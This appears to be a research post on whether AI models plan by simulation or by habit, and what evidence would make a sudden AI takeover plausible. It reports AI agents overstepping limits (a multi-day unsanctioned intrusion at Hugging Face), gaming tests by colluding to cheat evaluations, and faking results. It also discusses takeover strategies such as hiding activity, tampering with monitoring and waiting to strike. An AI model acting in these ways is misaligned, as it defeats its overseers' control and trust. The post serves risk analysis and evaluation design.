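Under the simulation hypothesis, the model compares several sequences of actions before it acts, using an approximate world model f̂(s, a) to predict the result of each action a in a situation s. Under the routine hypothesis, the model has learned a rule π(s, g) that maps a situation s and a goal g directly to an action, without predicting what would follow. Such routines can be very general, such as "when a command fails, read the error message", which is useful on almost any computer.

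On an ordinary day, nobody could tell a driver who knows the street map from one who knows only which way drivers usually turn at each junction when heading for a given district.

| Situation | Driver with a map (simulation) | Driver with habits (routines) |
|---|---|---|
| A rule changes: a street becomes one-way | Corrects the map once, and every affected route changes | Learns the new turn where it caused trouble, and repeats the mistake elsewhere |
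| The plan fails midway: a closed road forces a detour | Plans from the new position about as well as from the old one | Does worse the further the detour leads from the usual routes |
| The obvious move is a trap: the street pointing at the destination is a dead end | Avoids it the first time, if the map shows the dead end | Turns in, unless similar dead ends have taught it not to |

In practice, these predictions distinguish the two hypotheses less clearly. A driver with a bad map also ends up in the dead end, and a driver with a good enough habit for handling closed roads copes with most detours. A reasoning model that writes "if I do this, then that will happen" learned to do so in training, so simulation can itself be a habit. The two hypotheses are therefore ends of a range, and models differ in how strange a situation can get before their predictions go wrong.

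### A proof that capable agents contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, in a certain class of environments, any agent that is good at enough goals must contain a world model. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

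Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ whose error obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof derives this estimate from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose a worn switch opens a door 70% of the time. The agent has to press it ten times and can aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action reveals which goal it chose. As r rises from 0 to 10, the best agent chooses "more than r" until r reaches 7, then changes to "at most r", because the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The change at r = 7 reveals that the switch works about seven times in ten. Repeating the procedure for every state and action yields the whole world model. An imperfect agent may change its choice at a slightly lower or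 higher r, which makes the estimate less exact.

The model must be more accurate when goals are longer and failures are fewer, but it can still miss rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 10%, the formula determines a probability of 50% to within about 7.5 percentage points and a probability of 1% to within about 1.5 points, so the agent might treat the rarer event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, but such an agent would drive into the dead end.

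The theorem brings the two hypotheses closer together but does not settle which is right. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. A huge collection of habits good enough to win all the bets would also meet the theorem's conditions. The result is also slightly circular, since an agent that picks the right side of every bet has already shown that it knows the odds. Still, the proof needs only n simple goals, so an agent could acquire a world model without anyone training it to build one.

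Several of the assumptions fail in the open world. The bets require the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, but nobody can recall a released virus or make an alarmed government forget. Opponents who learn also change how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, but keeps the other conditions on the environment. The competence condition may matter less than it seems, because in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

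The theorem covers only new goals in an environment the agent already handles well, which is a more serious limit for novel planning. Combining it with an earlier result, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. A takeover would require adapting to new environments, because its first steps would change the conditions for later steps.

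### Good predictions from a wrong model

An experiment with taxi routes comes close to testing the two drivers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

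The network had no coherent map, though. When two routes reach the same junction and have the same destination, the same onward journeys are possible. The network scored 0.10 on a test of whether it recognised this, where a true map would score 1. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of its turns with other legal ones, forcing it to find a new route. The share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The routine hypothesis predicts this sort of collapse, which could not have been foreseen from the original 99%.

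A second network was trained on random wandering instead of efficient trips. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, yet the map researchers reconstructed from its directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Varied training had made it robust without giving it a correct map. Today's leading models probably resemble this network more than the one trained on efficient trips, because they train on huge numbers of attempts, including failed ones.

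In the same paper's test of language models, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible often differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21 out of 1.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The formulas that best fitted the transformer's predictions made no physical sense and were different for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance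 at all.

They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to supply the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. No one seems to have published a rerun on a 2026 model.

The network failed with planets partly because Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins. It had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their network learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as Newton did.

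Both networks can predict an undisturbed orbit. If a collision knocked the planet off course, the Newtonian network should adjust within a few steps, while the Keplerian one would keep fitting an ellipse to positions from before the collision. Counterfactual simulation needs the Newtonian kind of model, because an action is also a disturbance. Liu and colleagues show that transformers can learn such a model, although they chose the settings knowing which law they were looking for.

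### Asking about changed worlds

A tester can ask a model questions that it could answer only with a good map of its environment, instead of inferring the map from the model's routes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores a world with no goal and unlimited restarts. It must then work out what a hidden part of the screen contains, notice when one of the rules changes, or reach a target pattern. The player knows the type of task in advance but not its details, so learning a single winning sequence doesn't help.

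The 517 human participants did better than all five models on every type of task. The models were o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and an open Qwen model. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile human score on each problem and gave each model one attempt.

How the models explored is more revealing than their scores. People spent an eighth of their actions restarting and another eighth waiting to see what would happen. After a restart, they often repeated the same moves, as an experimenter would. No model spent more than 7% of its actions on restarting and waiting combined, and Claude did not restart at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also noticed when new observations contradicted a rule they had learned, but kept using the rule.

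The models tested on AutumnBench are more than a year old, and no one has published results for their successors. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly in 2026, so the gap between people and models on AutumnBench may have closed too. GPT-6 Astra kept symbolic notes and wrote programs to predict patrols, which is the sort of behaviour Warrier and colleagues found missing in the models they tested.

The more recent *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary computer work. The researchers took tasks that an agent had already solved and broke an assumption its solution relied on, without telling the next agent. For example, a folder that the solution wrote to might become read-only. The goal stayed the same and was still achievable. The table gives some results from one of the three sets of tasks.

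| Model | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% |

The first three models differ by almost eight points on the original tasks but by only half a point on the changed ones, so the original scores were a poor guide to how the models would handle a surprise. Agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. When the researchers stated the change in the instructions, without advice on handling it, the agents regained much of their lost score. That fits learned habits, since an agent relying on them could still follow a new rule once told about it. But GPT-5.5 still solved three-quarters of the tasks after its usual approach had stopped working, which is hard to explain if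 it was only repeating learned habits. The drop is also larger than a typical surprise would cause, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated a known solution.

Training agents on changed environments improved their performance on changes they had not seen. Adaptation may therefore be partly a routine that developers can teach, and a weakness at adapting may not last long.

Tests from the autumn of 2026 still find similar weaknesses. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) reports that agents are still limited in how well they explore and revise their beliefs when hidden rules drift, even in simplified worlds. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), changing a game's layout or characters could slow an agent's learning even though the rules stayed the same. Such changes should not slow a planner that works from the rules.

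*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write world models as programs. Of 135 programs for games, 134 passed the validity checks, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference version. The most common error was adding structure that the reference lacked. Many situations allow several reasonable descriptions, so a mismatch does not necessarily show misunderstanding. For 11 open-ended situations, Claude built chance into ten of its programs, while GPT-5.6 Sol built it into only one. Planners using these programs would therefore produce different results about whether a fallback was needed.

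None of these studies tests the third prediction, about traps, on its own. The three-block problem from Blocksworld is a mild trap, but it is a textbook example, and models now solve such problems easily. A proper test would need traps that nobody has written about and that look harmless to anyone relying on habit.

### Forecasting events and predicting one's own effects

Grid worlds and folders are very different from governments and markets. Forecasting contests are more similar to them, and contamination is much less of a problem because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie with a team of ten professional forecasters, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A system that could only repeat what it had read should not be able to do this. The result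 also weakens the idea that language models understand code and mathematics but not human affairs.

Forecasting an event, however, is a different problem from predicting the result of an action. A forecaster estimates P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X has been observed. A planner needs P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if the planner brings X about. The planner therefore has to know what causes a correlation, while the forecaster can simply rely on it. For example, fighting often follows when a country evacuates its embassy, so an evacuation helps a forecaster predict fighting, but tricking the embassy into leaving would not start a war.

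Forecasters can also start from past frequencies for events such as elections, strikes and central bank decisions, but there are none for an action that nobody has taken. Forecasts do not usually affect the events in a contest, whereas people who discover a plot change their behaviour because of it. Good forecasting would help with parts of a takeover, such as estimating how long a government takes to respond to an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence that a system could foresee the response to its own unprecedented move. Questions of the form "if this policy is adopted, what will follow?" would be a closer test, though contests can score them only when someone adopts the policy.

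### Whether the mechanism matters

One reply is that the mechanism makes no difference. The sceptical argument depends on the claim that a plan without precedent requires simulation. If a large enough store of routines can handle unfamiliar tasks, that claim is false, and the argument fails just as it would if the models were simulating.

A comparison on the public ARC-AGI-3 games gives this answer some support. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes another agent that plans by writing a game's rules as a program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, tested how much such a program helps. Weaker models did best when they had to write one and check it against everything they had seen, though sometimes only by a narrow margin. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, finished every level without that requirement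 and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. But it still had to keep a description of the game in words, and it could run small programs at any time. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can do without one explicit form of world model, but not that it can do without a world model altogether.

The answer is right for situations that a test covers, including much of the technical work in a takeover, which testers can imitate fairly closely.

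Nobody can run a realistic test of a whole takeover, so any judgement about one has to extrapolate from smaller tests. How reliable that is depends heavily on whether the model simulates or relies on routines. Scores earned through routines apply to situations like the tested ones, and the shortest-route network in Manhattan shows how suddenly they can stop applying. If the model simulates, success in one situation is better evidence about another, provided its world model covers what is new there. Testers can partly check this by asking the model for predictions about each part of a situation and about how the parts interact.

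Neither simulation nor learned habits would be wholly reassuring. A planner that relies on habits may succeed over a much wider range than its testers suppose, as the wandering network did, and they would not know the limit of that range until the model went past it. The direct evidence for habits also comes mostly from models older than those with near-perfect scores. GPT-6 Astra and its successors may have moved from habits to simulation, or may just have far more habits, and no one has yet used the published tests of world models to find out which.

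## Which results would make sudden takeover plausible again

The table gives a rough judgement of how far the main tests place the same five demands on a planner as a sudden takeover would.

| Test | No precedent | Opponents who react | Hidden information | No practice run | Long duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench and the competition tasks | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
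| ARC-AGI-3 | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Earthborne Rangers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Vending-Bench Arena | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR's time horizon | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |

No test fully covers either reactive opponents or long duration. The rivals in Vending-Bench Arena are other language models. Real customers may ignore a business but seldom try to stop it. A simulated year of selling snacks takes thousands of messages, but the simulation's rules stay the same.

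High scores on separate tests don't add up to success at the combination, because the demands make one another harder.

### Thresholds already in use

TakeOverBench, a website launched by the campaigning groups PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, tracks progress towards an AI takeover. It describes four scenarios, in which AI systems take over with weapons of mass destruction, through persuasion, by improving themselves, or by colluding from powerful positions. For each, it lists the dangerous capabilities AI systems would need. Long-horizon planning is on every list except the one for self-improvement, which contains only the ability to develop AI.

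The site measures long-horizon planning by METR's time horizon, on a scale that originally ran from zero hours to 8 hours at 100%. A METR researcher objected that 8 hours was not enough for a takeover and gave 40 hours as METR's working lower bound, then softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold. The researcher reasoned that people can't start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. An AI system that did so while evading detection would have to make up for its weakness against opponents in some other way. On 29 January 2026 the site moved its 100% mark to 40 hours.

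The change cut Claude Opus 4.5's reading from 66% to 13%, although the model was the same. The scale also makes the danger look further off than it is. If the horizon doubles every four months, a reading of 50% is only four months from 100%, even though it looks like the halfway point. Going from 5% to 10% takes just as long.

Experience since then suggests that 40 hours may be too low. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March. The newer models that started businesses in November presumably had longer horizons, but all 15 businesses lost money. Although the businesses ran for only three days, the result fits METR's observation that agents rarely do as well in the real world as on its tasks.

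AI companies mostly set their thresholds by how much AI speeds up AI research. The table covers the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, or a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost | Records of critical development work, AI monitoring of people and AI systems inside the company, more security research and alignment testing |
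| OpenAI, "High" | The effect of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A high standard of security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
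| Google DeepMind, control | A model understands its situation and evades oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |

These thresholds measure different things. Anthropic's "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers, and the company revised its wording after readers noticed that it could mean either. Of the thresholds, only Google DeepMind's for control is directly about a model outwitting the people in charge of it.

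Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision "on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies as soon as Anthropic observes or expects a doubling.

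An early warning can sensibly count expectations of faster progress, because benchmark scores show it only after researchers have built the models that produced it. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it once recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check these expectations, and the material that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models.

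Even people with inside access found it hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report gave a speed-up of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

A threshold gives people time, but they may not use it to slow down. None of the measures Zinner lists is a pause. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September, while METR was still studying the company's acceleration.

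### Whether steady progress gives warning

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued against the Sable story on the grounds that AI has improved gradually, so dangerous abilities should appear in weak forms before strong ones, giving people time to study them and respond. The first systems able to attempt a takeover might also plan poorly and try too early, and their failures would then serve as a warning.

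The opposing argument is that steady gains in skill can change outcomes quickly. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, uses chess as an example in his essay *Horses*. Chess programs improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000, by his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%. On this view, an AI system could go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them without any jump in its underlying skill.

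The Elo formula allows a check on this argument. If d is a program's rating minus its opponent's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 rating points, and a score of 10% means trailing by the same amount. Moving from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that pace would raise the score from 10% to only 66%. The starting date is also doubtful, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. So the outcome did change faster than one might expect from a steady rise in ratings, but anyone watching the results had many years of warning.

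AI agents are improving much faster than chess programs did. The curve METR fits to its tasks has the same shape as the Elo curve, so its results can be put on the Elo scale. If the curve's slope, β, is 1, each doubling of the time horizon doubles the odds of success on any given task, a gain of 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 Elo points.

| Pace of improvement | Elo points a year | Time for success to rise from 10% to 90% |
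|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 50 | 15 years |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 206 | 44 months |
| Horizon doubles every 4 months | 361 | 25 months |
| Horizon doubles every 89 days | 494 | 19 months |
| Horizon doubles every 2 months | 722 | 13 months |

At these rates, success at a given task goes from rare to routine in roughly one to four years. Real curves are somewhat flatter than the one in this calculation, so the actual times would be longer. A takeover also differs from METR's tasks in ways that might make progress slower or faster.

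If a plan requires several skills at once, the change comes later and more abruptly. Suppose a plan needs five skills that improve together, and all five must succeed. The chance of that rises from 10% to 90% over about 575 Elo points, compared with 763 for a single skill. At a doubling every four months, the rise takes 19 months instead of 25, and it starts only after each skill has a 63% chance of success. If the skills improve together because they share a common cause, people will also have less chance to encounter one dangerous skill on its own and learn from it.

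The pace may not stay constant either. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the evidence similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety case.

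MacAskill's side is right that the change should take time, and the calculation suggests months or a few years. But there are no regular published results for takeover attempts, as there are for chess, so a rise in the chance of success from 10% to 50% would go unnoticed unless a test measured it or a model tried and failed. And a model that planned well might wait until it was likely to succeed before trying.

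### Reliability and recovery from mistakes

A plan with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, works only 37% of the time if every step has to succeed. For a 90% chance overall, each step needs to succeed about 99.9% of the time. That increase of 0.9 percentage points means making a tenth as many mistakes.

Recovery from mistakes can have the same effect. If a planner gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, a plan with n independent steps works with probability

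(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

The table applies this to a plan of 100 steps.

| Success per step | No mistakes repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A planner that gets 95% of its steps right and repairs nearly all its mistakes does better than one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Tests that count only first-try accuracy can therefore badly underestimate an agent. Recovery also explains how models can complete long software tasks despite making many small errors, since an agent can see that something is wrong when a program crashes.

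A planner can repair only mistakes that it notices and can undo. Suppose ten of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as approaching an official who might report the conversation. If each of those ten has a 95% chance of success, the plan has at most a 60% chance of success, even if the planner repairs every other mistake. Takeover therefore depends most on reliability at steps that allow no second try, which most of the tests measure poorly or not at all.

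A system might not need a high chance of success on any single plan. If it tried ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 65%. But the plans would be independent only if one failure did not put people on guard against the rest. A system might also try a plan with a 10% chance of success if it expected people to shut it down anyway.

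### How much notice the tests gave in 2026

The best ARC-AGI-3 score went from under 1% in March to nearly 100% in September. Someone who had decided to act once a model passed 25% in the standard harness would not have acted until late July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. They would then have had at most about two months before GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% in the provider's harness.

People would have spent much of that time finding out what had happened. METR, for example, needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration. If a sign came a year before the danger, and people took three months to confirm it and then ten to tighten security, they would finish a month too late.

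A real incident in the same summer shows another way to lose the lead time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested carried out an unsanctioned multi-day intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The best published ARC-AGI-3 score was then 7.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model behind the intrusion may not have scored that low.

The dates don't support that conclusion, because the models differed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) quotes OpenAI describing a model from earlier in the story as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol". But OpenAI had been training that model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, so a similar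 size doesn't imply similar behaviour. The standard harness also made GPT-5.6 Sol's score misleadingly low. The comparison does show that anyone who relied on published scores would have had no warning.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two days after the report came out, Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In an interview with Patel, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), she said it might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

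Readers asked how a takeover could follow so soon, since most ways of seizing power by force seemed out of reach within six months. Cotra explained that her six-month forecast was only that agents would be able to run secretly and persistently inside an AI company. She thought this could grow into control of the company as people handed over more of its work. Governments and armies that depended on the company's systems might then be exposed. The six months end in late February 2027, so the forecast is still open.

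There are reasons to doubt the 50%. Nobody has defined the distance between cheating on a test and taking over the world, so the number reflects an informed investigator's alarm more than any measurement. The agents were also trying to do well on a test and showed no sign of wanting power. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' finding that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", and an unprecedented plan would need those abilities most.

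In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to describing agents as going rogue because he thinks it attributes human motives to software and hides more important issues. Others blamed poor containment and asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the test computers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security to be enough as agents improve, which makes that explanation less reassuring.

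The incident still matters, despite the strong objections to the 50%. Intrusion is a well-documented human activity, so the incident is weak evidence of novel planning, but it shows that agents with poor judgement can take serious unauthorised actions in the real world. Incidents like this also give warning that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But the value of such incidents as warnings depends on prompt disclosure, and Moody describes another incident that OpenAI seems to have known about for months before the public did.

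### Judging work that nobody can check

An AI attempting a takeover would have to make many decisions before anyone could know whether they were right. Scientists face a similar problem when they decide which projects are worth doing before they have results.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models did about as well as guessing, and one did worse.

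With only 92 pairs, chance has a large effect on these scores. A score of 60% means about 55 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The best of several models could reach it by luck, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model's judgement is worse than random. The experts could also be wrong about some proposals, so a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right.

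Yet GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. It can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, where the screen shows the effect of each move, but it has not shown that it can tell a promising research proposal from a weak one. This agrees with METR's finding that models designed no useful tests of AI systems. The contrast is the best current evidence for a narrower version of the sceptical argument, which is that models can plan in new situations as long as they get feedback on whether they are right.

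### A combined threshold

A test that could make sudden takeover a live possibility again would need to combine four conditions.

1. New rules. A team with no connection to the model's developers writes the rules, so that practice on similar worlds gives as little help as possible.
2. Opponents who react. People try to detect and stop the model's plan, and can change their defences during the test.
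3. Success that is hard to verify. The model gets no score along the way and has to judge for itself whether a deception has worked or an alliance will hold.
4. High reliability on a first attempt. The model gets one try at each scenario, with no restarts.

No single condition is enough to make sudden takeover plausible. GPT-6 Astra copes with new rules, chess and poker programs have beaten the best human opponents for years, and Fast Downward solved every small Blocksworld problem on its first attempt. None of these systems could take over anything. A model that met all four conditions would have shown the abilities that sceptics say language models lack.

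A harmless version might be a political game lasting several weeks. Forty paid players would run an invented country with an unfamiliar constitution, and the model would have to get a particular law passed. Some players would know that one participant had a hidden aim, and would earn a bonus for discovering that aim and blocking it. The players and the model could lie to each other. Human teams should play the model's role in other runs, because the model's success rate means little until people know how hard the task is.

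To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time, testers would need 29 successes in 29 independent games. That would be expensive, but AI companies already pay for large evaluations. The test would also need a good harness and a generous budget, because without them a capable model could score low and testers could miss the warning.

People should start preparing well before a model reaches 90%. If its success followed the Elo curve and its horizon doubled every four months, going from 10% to 90% would take about two years, and going from 50% to 90% would take about one. At the pace of progress on ARC-AGI-3, going from 10% to 90% would take a few months. It is therefore reasonable to tighten security and agree on what to do next when a model first succeeds about 10% of the time.

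No public result meets this combined threshold of a high success rate over many one-try scenarios with new rules, opponents and hard-to-verify work. Models have made the most progress in handling new rules. Their successes against opponents come mainly from simulations, and they still seem weak at judging work that is hard to verify. Unreleased models may be better, so testers would need access to them before release.

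Meeting the threshold would make the Sable scenario plausible again, because the step with the least precedent is predicting how a world struck by disaster will react. It would also make TakeOverBench's scenarios of takeover by weapons or persuasion plausible again, to the extent that they depend on a single plan that outwits people. Passing would not prove that a model could carry out any of these scenarios, since a country of 40 players is far simpler than the world. But it would no longer be reasonable to dismiss them on the grounds that language models cannot plan without precedent.

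Cotra's scenario of agents taking control of an AI company is an intermediate case. The agents could begin with familiar steps, such as hiding activity and tampering with monitoring, while the company kept supplying computers and better models. They might need little novel planning until late, and by then a more capable model could do the planning. A sudden seizure of power could therefore follow a slow and fairly ordinary beginning, so research acceleration and incidents are worth watching as well as planning tests.

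Gradual scenarios never depended on the threshold. TakeOverBench's scenario of AI systems colluding from powerful positions could start with people giving those systems their positions, and Christiano's scenario could happen without a plan. Christiano has become more worried. According to Forbes Australia's *Sock puppets* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents in the July incident were also gaming a test, and they used poor judgement in doing so.
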